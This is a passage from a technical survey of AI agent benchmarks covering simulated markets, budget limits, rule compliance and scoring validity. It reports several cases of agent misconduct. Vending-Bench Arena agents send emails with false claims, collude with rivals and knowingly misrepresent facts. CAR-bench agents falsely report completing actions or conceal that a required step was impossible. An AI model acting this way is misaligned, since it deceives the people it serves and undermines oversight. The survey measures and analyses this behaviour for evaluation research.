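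To find such emails, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first classified each message with the models' names hidden. It then listed the factual claims, such as a price, a stock level or a past payment, and a program compared them with the simulator's records. An email with a materially false claim counted as misaligned regardless of its first label. The program skipped claims about same-day bank balances because balances change constantly and many honest statements would have looked false.

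By this method, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 simulations, and 59 of the 79 businesses sent at least one. About 65% of them contained a false claim, and 21% involved collusion. When Li and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with other judges, the misalignment rate was 11.5% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 10.4% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

The agreement between the models is reassuring, but the check against human judgment was small. One researcher labelled 50 emails, and the first-stage classifier caught only four of the seven the researcher considered misaligned. The true rate may therefore be higher than 12.6%.

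"Misaligned" also covers honest mistakes. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Li and colleagues don't require evidence of intent. Sonnet 4.6 judged the available summaries of the agents' reasoning and confirmed deliberate intent for none of the 131 emails with false claims. The summaries omit some of the reasoning, so the true number could be higher. Another 69 emails looked acceptable, but the reasoning behind them showed that the agent was knowingly misrepresenting something.

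Agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked with a banking tool. In 73% of these cases, the agent had looked at its transactions within the previous simulated day. Another 70 false claims were about supposed product transfers, which no tool recorded.

Li and colleagues argue that confusion isn't the whole explanation, because agents kept 57% of the promises they made in misaligned emails to transfer money or goods, compared with 32% in neutral emails. This shows that the agents could act on what they wrote, but they may still not have known that their claims about past payments were false.

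### Low stock and a rival's earlier conduct

The odds that an agent would send a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when its inventory was in the lowest quarter for that simulation, and 1.65 times as high when at least one of the last five emails from the same competitor had been misaligned. Either ratio would raise a 12.6% chance of an email being misaligned to about 19%.

The association with a rival's conduct is the stronger finding. It remained when Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself, so it isn't only because some models behave worse than others. When Gemini or GPT supplied the labels, the association with low stock was weaker and could have been due to chance.

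Both findings are observational. Two agents that disagree about a missing delivery might each make false claims without either copying the other. Low stock might lead an agent to lie to get supplies, or it might coincide with a busy period when the agent makes more mistakes. Researchers could test for a causal effect by changing one thing in a random half of the simulations, such as reducing an agent's stock or sending it a scripted dishonest email.

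The study found no sign that stronger models were more dishonest or targeted weaker ones, but with only 12 models it could have missed a moderate relationship. Misaligned emails became less common over the year, the opposite of what Li and colleagues expected.

The instructions may also affect how agents behave. Li and colleagues told agents to run a profitable business and found no mention of deception or collusion in the 52 archived requests they could search. Other Arena tests have applied more pressure. In a test of Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions threatened to shut down agents that made too little money, according to *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card. Agents' behavior in that test isn't directly comparable with their behavior when they are simply told to make a profit.

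### Buyers, auctions and slogans

ERPBench and Vending-Bench Arena score only sellers. In Magentic Marketplace, which Gagan Bansal and colleagues introduced in 2025, assistant agents act for customers and service agents act for businesses. According to Li and colleagues, it measures how much the participants benefit, how efficiently they search, and whether manipulation or bias affects their transactions. It can therefore detect a sale that is bad for the buyer, while Vending-Bench Arena measures only the seller's money. But each transaction is separate, so agents don't run low on stock or deal with the same rivals for a year.

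*Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) adds competition for supplies and for customers' attention. Twenty models run shops for six rounds. In each round they bid for a limited supply of eight products, and the highest bidders pay what they offered. They then set prices and write a slogan. Each buyer has a hidden description, such as thrifty or ethical, and is more likely to notice sellers whose slogans resemble it. Buyers choose the cheapest seller with stock among those they notice.

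Profits varied widely across the 20 models, most of which date from 2025 or earlier. Over ten simulations, Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of 36,589 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made 26,104. Together they earned just over half of the total profit, while ten models earned less than 1,500 each. Qwen3 30B-A3B earned nothing because it never produced a valid bid.

Profit depended much more on supplies than on slogans. The rank correlation between profit and the share of demand a model filled was 0.88, compared with 0.16 between profit and how well the model's slogan matched the buyers. The first correlation is partly arithmetic, since a shop that sells more goods usually earns more. o3 filled the largest share of demand, 42%, but its profit of 13,368 wasn't the highest because its profit margin was lower than those of the Gemini models.

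Zheng and colleagues tested only one market configuration, and all 20 models bid in the same auctions. The weaker models may have done badly partly because stronger bidders took the stock. Some of the weaker models might have made a reasonable profit in a market without the two Gemini models.

### Whether the score describes the agent or its rivals

A competitive score always describes an agent in a particular field of opponents. One can separate the contributions of the agent and the field with a simple model:

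V(i, F) = m + aᵢ + f_F + g(i, F)

V(i, F) is agent i's score against field F, and m is the average over all agents and fields. The term aᵢ is how much better or worse the agent does than average across fields, and f_F is how easy or hard the field is for everyone. The last term, g(i, F), is how much better or worse the agent does against field F than the other terms predict. If it is close to zero for every agent, rankings stay the same when the opponents change.

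In ERPBench the interaction was far from zero. Without it, each model's value would have risen by 11.8 million from Solo to Arena, the average change across the six models. Gemini's change was 82.8 million above that average, and DeepSeek's was 29.4 million below it. With only two fields, we can't tell whether Gemini does well against language models in general or only against these five. Each model also faces slightly different opponents in Arena because it never competes with itself.

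Researchers could learn more by putting each model in turn into a market with the same three rivals, then repeating the test with other groups of three. If a model came first in nearly every market, its lead would be evidence about the model itself. If it led only against cautious sellers, researchers could report that too. The rivals would still behave differently in each test because they would be reacting to a different agent, but that reaction is part of what the test measures.

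Such a test doesn't need all 715 possible groups of four from 13 models. In a balanced schedule of 13 games, every pair meets exactly once and each model plays four times. Andon Labs reports that a solo year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol. At that price per model, 13 games would cost about $5,400 and all 715 about $297,000. The 13 games would still need repeating several times to separate the effect of the opponents from luck, and more expensive models would increase the cost.

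The choice of opponents also has to suit the purpose. Fixed programs let researchers compare a new model with last year's, but ERPBench suggests that success against them may not carry over to a market of language models. A shop that wants a pricing agent needs to know how it would do against the shop's own competitors, some of them run by people, but the opponents in these tests were all programs or language models. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* instead has agents compete for profit with real businesses and customers, where nobody chooses the full set of competitors in advance.

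## Limits on cost, time and permitted actions

An agent that outsells its rivals is still a poor choice for a shop if it costs more to run than it earns. Companies therefore set operating limits on the money, time and computing a deployed agent may use, and on the actions it may take. A correct result can come too late or cost too much to be useful. An agent can also reach the correct result by breaking a rule about permitted actions, and sometimes those rules mean it shouldn't finish the task at all.

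### Success within a budget

Success within a budget B is the share of tasks that an agent both solves and finishes at a cost of at most B:

S(B) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × [cᵢ ≤ B]

N is the number of tasks, sᵢ is 1 if the agent solved task i and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is the amount of money, time or another resource used on task i. The bracket equals 1 if cᵢ is within the budget and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a slow agent solves 80 of 100 tasks, but only 45 within ten minutes, while a fast agent solves 70, including 60 within ten minutes. With no time limit, the slow agent leads by 80% to 70%, but with a ten-minute limit, the fast agent leads by 60% to 45%. Whoever is waiting for the result sets this deadline. The environment doesn't change while the agents work, unlike in the tests with a running clock.

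Average times don't show such a reversal. An agent that takes nine minutes on every task always meets the deadline. Another agent could take one minute on 80% of tasks and 41 minutes on the rest, which also averages nine minutes, but it would miss the deadline on one task in five. To calculate how often an agent succeeds within a limit on time or money, researchers need to know how much it used on each task.

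### How leaderboards report cost

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) made an early case for reporting accuracy and cost together. It argues that leaderboards that ignore cost encourage researchers to build extremely expensive agents just to reach the top. It recommends plotting accuracy against cost in dollars, because substitutes such as a model's parameter count don't show what a user would pay. On such a plot, an agent is Pareto-optimal if no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

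The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists the accuracy and cost of the best run for each combination of model and harness, and marks the Pareto-optimal agents. The best of several runs tends to look better than the typical run a buyer would get.

Google's Android Bench, which tests agents on building and changing phone apps, reports cost and time next to the pass rate. The table shows six of the 17 models in the November 2026 version, from Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026). The time and cost figures each cover all 30 tasks. The last column is the cost divided by the average number of tasks solved.

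| Model | Pass rate (%) | 95% interval (%) | Hours | Cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 40.0 | 24–56 | 70.7 | $1,575 | $131 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.3 | 22–52 | 56.6 | $1,150 | $103 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29.3 | 15–43 | 26.6 | $100 | $11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.0 | 13–42 | 7.9 | $376 | $45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.3 | 7–29 | 12.0 | $10 | $2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10.7 | 4–17 | 6.2 | $5 | $2 |

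Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest pass rate, but GPT-6.1 Sol costs about 6% as much, and their intervals overlap so much that the difference in pass rates could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra isn't Pareto-optimal on cost, because GPT-6.1 Sol is cheaper and has a slightly higher pass rate. It is Pareto-optimal on time, at about 16 minutes per task compared with 53. The models ran with different harnesses and reasoning settings, so a cheaper setting might change a model's position.

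These averages are more informative than a pass rate alone, but they don't show how many tasks each agent would solve within, say, an hour. Many research papers disclose even less. *ParEvalLayer* (2026) cites an audit that found many agent benchmark papers gave too little information about costs, harnesses and scoring for outsiders to interpret the results.

### Measuring, announcing and enforcing a limit

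Researchers can let an agent run past a limit and not count any later success, or they can stop it at the limit. If the agent doesn't know about a time limit, both methods should give about the same success rate, because it behaves the same way until the time runs out. Stopping the agent saves the cost of any further work, but it can leave a task half done, for example with a flight booked but no hotel.

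Telling an agent its time limit can change its success rate. An agent that knows it has ten minutes could skip a last round of checks or choose a simpler method. In the example above, the slow agent might then solve more than 45 tasks in time, or it might rush and make more mistakes, and a score calculated afterwards can't show which would happen.

*AgentSLABench* enforces its limits but doesn't report whether the agents know about them. Each of its 16 tasks comes with a number of processor cores, an amount of memory, a time limit and permission or refusal to use the network. Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers, applies these limits, and a run that exceeds them ends and counts as a failure. The benchmark also calculates an adjusted score:

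adjusted score = success × min(1, b₁/u₁) × min(1, b₂/u₂) × min(1, b₃/u₃)

Here b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the budgets for time, money and memory, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the amounts the agent used. By this formula, a correct result that costs twice its budget scores 0.5, but elsewhere the paper states that any run over budget scores 0. The money budget appears in the formula but not in the published list of limits.

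The adjusted scores all equalled the ordinary success rates, so the adjustments did not affect the results. On retail, coding, shopping and travel tasks, agents with hand-written logic for that kind of task succeeded in 67% to 100% of runs. General methods, such as having a model alternate between reasoning and acting, failed every time. With only three random seeds per task, the 95% intervals for three of the four specialised agents run from 0% to 100%.

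The limits in AgentSLABench barely constrained the specialised agents. The retail agent typically used 0.142 seconds of its 180-second limit. The paper lists the coding agent as using 95% of its time budget, but the 2.84 seconds it used is just under 1% of the 300 allowed. AgentSLABench therefore shows how to enforce resource limits, but not how much those limits lower success rates.

*Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compared two open-source personal assistants, OpenClaw and the much smaller NanoBot, between April and June 2026, and applied limits afterwards. Both assistants used the same old, cheap model, gpt-4o-mini, so the comparison is mainly between harnesses. Of 100 tasks, OpenClaw fully completed 31 and NanoBot 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

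For 23 of these tasks, they also measured time and memory. Each assistant completed six. OpenClaw used a median of 34 seconds and 2.9 GB of memory, while NanoBot used 10 seconds and 0.14 GB. In 18 of the 23 tasks, NanoBot did at least as well as OpenClaw and used no more time or memory, but both assistants failed ten of those 18. The two assistants also had different tools and settings, so the extra time and memory can't be attributed to the size of OpenClaw's harness alone.

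The completion figures are less certain than the resource figures. Each assistant attempted each task once, and one person who knew which assistant was which scored the results. The same 23 tasks also have scores from the larger test, and these differ for eight tasks with OpenClaw and ten with NanoBot. The records don't show whether the assistants behaved differently or the scoring changed.

### Rules and impossible requests in a car

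τ-bench's checker can miss it when an agent breaks a rule, but *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) checks compliance directly. Its agent is a car's voice assistant that must follow 19 rules and has 58 tools for navigation, windows, lights, email and other functions. A program checks 12 of the rules, and a language model checks the other seven. Gemini 2.5 Flash simulates the driver.

Kirmayr and colleagues illustrate the three types of task with a request to open the sunroof. In the ordinary version, the driver wants it half open. The rules require the agent to check the weather first, and to open the sunshade fully before the sunroof or together with it. One agent set both correctly but never checked the weather, so it failed.

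In the ambiguous version, the driver doesn't specify how far to open the sunroof. The agent is supposed to check the driver's stored preferences before asking. The stored preference was 50%, but one agent didn't check and opened the sunroof completely. In tasks like this, an unnecessary question also counts as a failure because it distracts the driver.

In the impossible version, the tool that moves the sunshade is missing, so the agent can't open the sunroof without breaking a rule and should tell the driver so. One agent instead opened the sunroof and reported that the sunshade was fully open. Other impossible tasks remove one setting from a tool or part of the information it returns.

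Kirmayr and colleagues ran each task three times. The table shows how often models solved a task at least once and how often they solved it all three times (pass^k with k = 3).

| Model | Ordinary, once (%) | Ordinary, all three (%) | Impossible, once (%) | Impossible, all three (%) | Ambiguous, once (%) | Ambiguous, all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93 | 80 | 71 | 48 | 68 | 46 |
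| GPT-5 | 88 | 66 | 82 | 60 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 61 | 81 | 57 | 70 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69 | 57 | 45 | 31 | 46 | 22 |

Somewhat newer models did only slightly better overall. *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 solved 60% of tasks in all three attempts and GLM-5.2 solved 63%, averaged over the three task types. On ambiguous tasks, they solved 39% and 48%.

Some of the failures are caused by the simulated driver, which also judges whether the agent admitted a limit in the impossible tasks. Kirmayr and colleagues ran GPT-5 five times on each task and inspected every failure. They found that the simulated driver's errors alone had lowered the share of tasks solved all five times by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the type of task.

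### How often agents hide a limit

According to the CAR-bench project page, GPT-5 hallucinates 40% of the time on impossible tasks. That figure is too high because it is the share of tasks with at least one failure in three attempts. GPT-5 failed 26% of individual attempts, and an attempt can fail for reasons other than hallucination, such as an invalid tool call.

Kirmayr and colleagues also examined failures by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on tasks the models solved in none, one or four of five attempts. On impossible tasks, GPT-4.1 falsely claimed to have done something in about 40% of cases. GPT-5 more often concealed a problem (about 70% of cases), for example by not mentioning that it couldn't make a required weather check. These percentages appear to be shares of the failures examined, not of all attempts.

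Kirmayr and colleagues argue that models prioritize completing a request over following the rules, because training rewards answers that look complete. This explanation fits the impossible tasks well. But GPT-5 checked the weather before opening the sunroof in some runs and not in others, so part of the problem is that the model applies rules inconsistently.

Better instructions reduced the inconsistency in Wu and colleagues' tests. TRACE compares an agent's successful and failed runs, writes guidance for each kind of operation, and gives the agent the relevant guidance at every turn. With GPT-5.5, it raised the share of tasks solved all three times from 60% to 95%, but these included the tasks used to write the guidance. In a fairer test, on 30 hidden tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose from 50% to 70%, a gain of only six tasks. Following the rules more reliably also took more money and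 time, with the cost per attempt rising from 17 to 27 cents and the median time from 21 to 26 seconds.

Some models are already too slow to use in a car. In Kirmayr and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 took about 23 seconds for each call to the model, Claude Sonnet 4 about 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 1. Gemini solved 48% of ordinary tasks in all three attempts, compared with 66% for GPT-5. One track of the CAR-bench competition specifies which model to use and rewards low delay as well as reliability, according to *Policy as Code* (2026). Entrants can improve only the harness, for example by making it call the model less often between tool calls.

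CAR-bench tests whether an agent obeys its rules, but not whether the rules are good. In one impossible task, a driver whose windows are fogged asks for the front defroster. The rules require a higher fan speed with the defroster, but the fan control is missing. The correct response is to explain this and leave the defroster off, though a driver might reasonably prefer a defroster with a weak fan. The agent without TRACE turned on the defroster and didn't mention the missing step, so the driver couldn't decide whether to use it without the higher fan speed.

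Kirmayr and colleagues also point out that a production car would probably have separate software to block unsafe actions, so an agent could try a forbidden action, get an error and correct itself. Such software can keep a sunroof from opening, but it can't stop the agent from telling the driver something false.

### Completing web tasks without breaking rules

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) adds rules to office work on the web. Its 375 tasks use GitLab, where programmers store code; the administration pages of an online shop; and SuiteCRM, which manages customer records. A rule might require the agent to ask before deleting a record, bar the agent from financial reports, or forbid it to invent a missing email address. Company rules outrank the user's preferences, which outrank the task's instructions. If a company requires private code repositories, for example, the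 agent must keep a new one private even when the user asks for a public one.

The main measure, completion under policy, gives credit only if the agent finishes the task and breaks no rule:

CuP = (1/N) × Σ Cᵢ × [Vᵢ = 0]

Here Cᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i, and Vᵢ is the number of violations. This metric has the same form as success within a budget, with the budget set to zero violations.

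Levy and colleagues tested three agents based on GPT-4o and gave them the rules again at every step. On average, the agents completed 24.3% of tasks but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so they broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed. These figures count a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded. When all three attempts had to succeed without breaking a rule, the agents completed only 2% to 5% of tasks.

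An agent can have a small gap between the two measures without being careful. WebVoyager had the smallest gap, completing 12.8% of tasks overall and 10.3% without violations. Levy and colleagues explain that it seldom got far enough for the rules to matter.

Completion without violations fell from 18.2% for tasks with one rule to 7.1% for tasks with five or more, while ordinary completion hardly changed. Levy and colleagues take this as evidence that agents struggle with several rules at once. But as with multiple traits in AgentPersonaBench, a fall this steep could occur even if the rules didn't interfere with each other. When a task had one rule, agents followed it in about 75% of the tasks they completed. If they followed each of five rules independently at that rate, they would complete about 6% of tasks without violations.

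The checker may also count too many violations. It decides whether an agent asked for permission by comparing the agent's message with a required text, so a clear question in different words could fail. The simulated user always agrees when asked, so these tasks don't test whether agents accept a refusal. Agents do get credit for asking, whereas PersonaCUABench penalised agents for stopping when the user had told them to stop.

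### Finding the best option within the limits

Some limits come from the user and leave many acceptable answers. In *COMPASS*, by Qin, Bai and colleagues (2025), a traveller might want the cheapest flight and hotel for five days in Yellowstone in August, for no more than $2,200. The price cap is a hard constraint, so a plan over $2,200 fails. A plan for $2,150 meets the constraint but is a poor answer if most acceptable plans cost less.

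The 281 tasks cover trips to 20 American national parks and use real hotel and flight data. Some also need a trail permit, which restricts the dates. GPT-5 plays the user and may reveal constraints gradually. To find the right answer, a program lists every combination of offers that meets the hard constraints and calculates

x* = arg min f(x), for x in F

where F is the set of acceptable plans and f(x) is what the user wants to minimise, such as the price. In other tasks, the user wants as many features from a wish list as possible. Qin and colleagues count a plan as feasible if it is in F, and as near-optimal if it ranks in the top 5% or 10% of F.

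The commercial models found feasible plans in about 70% to 90% of tasks but near-optimal ones in only about 20% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the top 10% in 57% of tasks, and in 66% when it could write programs that called the search tools. Only about 0.5% of its tool calls were faulty when it worked without programs, so faulty calls don't explain the gap.

Qin and colleagues blame too little searching. Stronger models made more distinct searches and saw more offers. In one example, GPT-5 checked dates in early, middle and late August and avoided weekends, when trips cost more. Claude Sonnet 4 tried two dates and booked a hotel that didn't match the flight. But more searching didn't always help. Without programs, Sonnet 4.6 did worse on tasks where it made more than 30 distinct calls, perhaps because it lost track of the results or because those tasks were harder.

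COMPASS's ranking doesn't show how much money the user loses. A plan outside the top 10% could cost $3 or $600 more than the best one. Searching also costs the operator money, so an agent on a tight budget may have good reason to stop at a merely acceptable plan. COMPASS would be more useful for choosing an agent if it reported both the user's extra cost and the search cost.

### Whether the choice of limit is arbitrary

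One objection to all such tests is that a limit is arbitrary unless it comes from a real deployment. In the example with 100 tasks, setting the limit at ten minutes makes the fast agent win. AgentSLABench is open to this objection because its limits are rough figures based on pilot runs. Its retail task allows 180 seconds, 900 times the 200 milliseconds that the paper gives as a realistic requirement for this kind of decision.

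Researchers can avoid choosing a single limit by plotting S(B) for every budget. Salman and colleagues did this for the 23 tasks on which they measured resources. The table gives some points on their curves.

| Limit per task | Completed by OpenClaw | Completed by NanoBot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 3 |
| 30 seconds | 5 | 5 |
| 60 seconds | 5 | 6 |
| No time limit | 6 | 6 |
| 192 MB of memory | 0 | 6 |
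| 1 GB of memory | 0 | 6 |
| No memory limit | 6 | 6 |

Someone with a small computer can see that only NanoBot would work, while someone with plenty of memory and half a minute per task has no reason to prefer either. The curves for the slow and fast agents in the earlier example must cross above ten minutes. A buyer who knows where they cross can choose between them based on their own deadline.

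A curve answers the objection for resources if the agent would behave the same way under every limit. If agents change their plans when they know the deadline, researchers need separate runs at several announced limits, which cost more. Real deployments also limit time, memory and money together, and separate curves don't show how many tasks stay within all three limits. Researchers can calculate that number only if they keep the time, memory and cost figures for each task.

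Rules are harder to plot on a curve than cost or time because they have no natural scale. Levy and colleagues come closest by reporting results by number of rules, but this counts a ban on opening a page the same as a ban on deleting customer records. A company choosing an agent would learn more from a test with its own rules. Levy and colleagues built their rules from reusable templates, so a company can substitute its own and rerun the same tasks.

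## Checking that a modified benchmark still measures the agent

Modifying a benchmark creates a new test, and a lower score on it can have several causes. If a company replaces a benchmark's rules with its own and an agent then scores 12 points lower, the agent may be bad at following the new rules. But a rule may also have made some tasks impossible, the checker may still be testing for the old result, or the score may have dropped by chance.

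### Finding out why the score fell

The designer first checks that the modified tasks can still be solved, by writing a script that makes the right tool calls, running it under the new condition and seeing whether it passes the checker. For example, the designer might modify the keyboard and thermostat exchange from τ-bench so that the first exchange call always times out. The script should retry the call after the error and leave the database in the correct state. But if the shop's software counts the failed call as the one exchange allowed per order, it will refuse the second call, and no agent could pass.

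A script can also succeed where no agent could, because its author knows the answer. If a retrofit deletes the only mention of an order number, the script can still contain that number. Designers therefore need to trace every value in the script to something the agent can look up, work out or ask for. If any value can't be traced this way, the task doesn't meet the solvability constraint that Wang and colleagues set for their noise.

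*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a check that takes less work. It removed, added or falsified one piece of information in tasks from two existing benchmarks. A language model then compared each original task with its modified version to confirm that the goal was the same and the task could still be solved. The paper also used the benchmarks' automatic checks where they existed. But a model's opinion that a task is solvable is weaker evidence than a working solution.

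An agent that does nothing should fail every modified task. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, added hazards to tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps. They confirmed that an agent could not pass any of the 3,678 resulting versions by doing nothing.

If the retrofit adds or removes information, designers must also know whether the agent needs that information. *LHAW* (2026) deletes parts of a task's instructions and rates each part on how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. Deleting a detail that any agent would guess tests very little.

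To test the effect of added information, *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) compares three versions of a task: one with the correct information, one with wrong information in the same form, and one with neither. If the added information is a user profile, the wrong version could be another person's profile. Suppose an agent solves 50% of tasks with no profile, 60% with the right one and 40% with the wrong one. The 20-point gap between the right and wrong profiles shows that their content matters, but the right profile raises the success rate by only 10 points over having no profile.

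When the new condition changes the correct outcome, the checker has to change too. Otherwise it can wrongly fail an agent for stopping, as happened in PersonaCUABench. In a task about a company takeover, Xu and colleagues deleted a figure that the calculation needed. The correct answer stayed the same, but the agent now had to ask the simulated user for the figure, so they added that step to the evaluation.

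Designers can test a grader on runs whose outcomes they already know to be right or wrong. Lia and Roy Dipta built 21 such runs to test how well their grader detects seven kinds of failure, and it classified all 21 correctly. With an average of only three runs per kind, this test would catch a badly broken grader but could miss occasional errors.

### Mistakes in the original scoring

A modified benchmark keeps the mistakes of the original. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 widely used benchmarks and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity, and whether designers report known weaknesses. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve each task if and only if it has the skill being tested. It has outcome validity if a pass means the agent completed the task. They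 assessed ten benchmarks and found that seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity.

These problems can raise or lower scores. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because the right response to those requests is to refuse and leave the database unchanged. These tasks could hide the effect of a retrofit, because an agent that gives up early after tool errors will still pass them.

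Website changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 points. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the checklist, describes a case where the agent did what the task asked but was marked as failing because the checker looked for a page element called "search-date" that the website no longer had. A retrofit that redesigns a web page can easily cause the same error.

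In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, two language models and two groups of people reviewed runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Of the benchmarks' 150 failure verdicts, 15.3% were wrong (95% interval 10% to 22%). The agent had succeeded in 10.7% of the 150 cases, and the task was broken in 4.7%. WebArena's checker had wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs, and WorkArena's had wrongly rejected none of 24. The reviewers did not check any runs marked as passes, so the study doesn't measure how often a benchmark accepts bad work.

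Errors of this size matter a lot for a single score but less for a paired comparison. Suppose an agent's score falls from 70% to 58%, and in both versions 10.7% of the runs the checker marked as failures actually succeeded. The corrected scores are about 73% and 62.5%, so the true drop is 10.7 points instead of 12. A retrofit distorts the comparison more when it creates new errors, because those affect only the modified benchmark's score.

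*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is about false passes. Developers usually write tests to confirm their own fix, so the tests in SWE-bench Verified can miss mistakes that those developers didn't make. One task in Django, a program for building websites, involves handing a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so it passed 25 patches that fail if the password is a number.

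To find such gaps, Yu and colleagues had a language model write tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. The model then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents at the end of 2025. The top five agents' scores fell by 12.0 to 16.6 points. The leader dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and fell to fifth place, and the second-place agent moved up to first with 65.4%.

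Stronger tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found that the new tests for 53 of them required details of the official fix that another correct fix might not share, and corrected those tests. Without the new tests for those 53 tasks, the average drop across the 30 agents would have been 11.2 points instead of 14.6, so part of the reported drop depends on how well the corrections worked.

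### The same harness for both versions

Comparing a modified benchmark's score with a published score for the original is risky, because the two often come from different harnesses. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the harness can affect scores by moving seven benchmarks into one shared harness. They kept each benchmark's tasks and success criteria but replaced its prompts, tool-call format and error handling.

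| Tasks | Model | Published score (%) | Score in shared harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, database | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0 | 55.7 |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2 | 28.7 |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1 | 45.6 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1-mini | 48.9 | 69.3 |

Some of these changes are larger than almost any drop researchers have attributed to difficult users or faulty tools. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on the database tasks rose mainly because the original harness had required it to write its actions as text and often failed to parse them.

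The reversal on τ-bench retail is less likely to reflect a real difference between the models. Zhu, Li and colleagues attribute it to GPT-4o's longer outputs, which delayed tool calls or broke the required format. If they are right, the shared harness suits GPT-4o poorly and isn't a fairer test of it. The harness's step limit also matters, since GPT-5-mini, one of the newer models they tested, ran out of steps in 32% of its failures. The published scores are also older, so differences in model versions or simulated users may have contributed to the reversal.

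Zhu, Li and colleagues also ran two sets of research tasks on the live web and on saved copies of web pages. On one set, GPT-4o-mini scored 31% with the live web and 68% with the saved pages. On the other, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 24.5% with the live web and 59% with the saved pages. Some live pages had disappeared or blocked the agent, and others were full of advertising. But the saved pages came from the benchmarks' own reference sources, which also made the right pages easier to find. Zhu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gap does not measure how much an unstable web lowers scores.

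Researchers can avoid these problems by running the original and modified tasks in the same harness at about the same time. Even then, the result may apply only to that harness, as with the WAREX results for network errors in the WebVoyager harness.

### A worked paired comparison

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once before a retrofit and once after it.

| | Solved after | Failed after | Total |
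|---|---|---|---|
| Solved before | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Failed before | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The agent lost 20 tasks and gained 8, so its score fell by 12 points. With L tasks lost, G gained and n in total, the standard error of the change is

√(L + G − (L − G)²/n) / n = √(28 − 1.44) / 100 ≈ 0.052

or 5.2 points. The 95% interval is the change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from about −22 to −2 points.

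Someone who had only the two totals would have to treat the runs as separate samples. The standard error would then be

√(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.58 × 0.42/100) ≈ 0.067

and the interval would run from about −25 to +1 points. It includes zero, so the same data would no longer show a clear drop. The interval is wider because this method treats the differences in difficulty between tasks as noise. In a paired comparison, a task that is easy both times or hard both times adds nothing to the change.

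McNemar's test addresses the same question using only the 28 tasks whose result changed. If the retrofit had no effect, each would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would happen about 3.6% of the time. Readers can do either calculation only if researchers publish the results for each task, or at least the numbers of gains and losses.

### What repeated runs add

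With one run of each version, nobody can tell which of the 20 lost tasks the agent lost because of the retrofit, since it would have failed some of them on a second run of the original. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, covering three models and two harnesses. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and setting the models to their least random mode didn't remove the variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists other sources of variation, including ambiguous tasks, tool errors and network delays.

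Repeated runs reduce this noise. Suppose two runs of the same version typically disagree on 18 of the 100 tasks. If the agent attempts each task five times per version and the average drop is still 12 points, the interval narrows to about −19 to −5. Even unlimited runs would only narrow it to about −18 to −6, because the 100 tasks are only a sample of the work the agent might do. Beyond a few runs per task, adding tasks narrows the interval more than adding runs.

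Repeating the runs also protects against problems that affect a whole run. The interval above assumes that chance affects each task independently. If the provider's servers are overloaded during the second run, the agent may fail many tasks at once, and those failures will look like an effect of the retrofit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small p-value from one run of each system can't establish that the systems differ. Alternating between the original and modified versions over several days would make such a problem less likely to affect only one of them.

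### Whether losses add up

Deployed agents often face vague requests, faulty tools and tight budgets together. Most studies change one condition at a time, so their results can't show what happens when several conditions combine.

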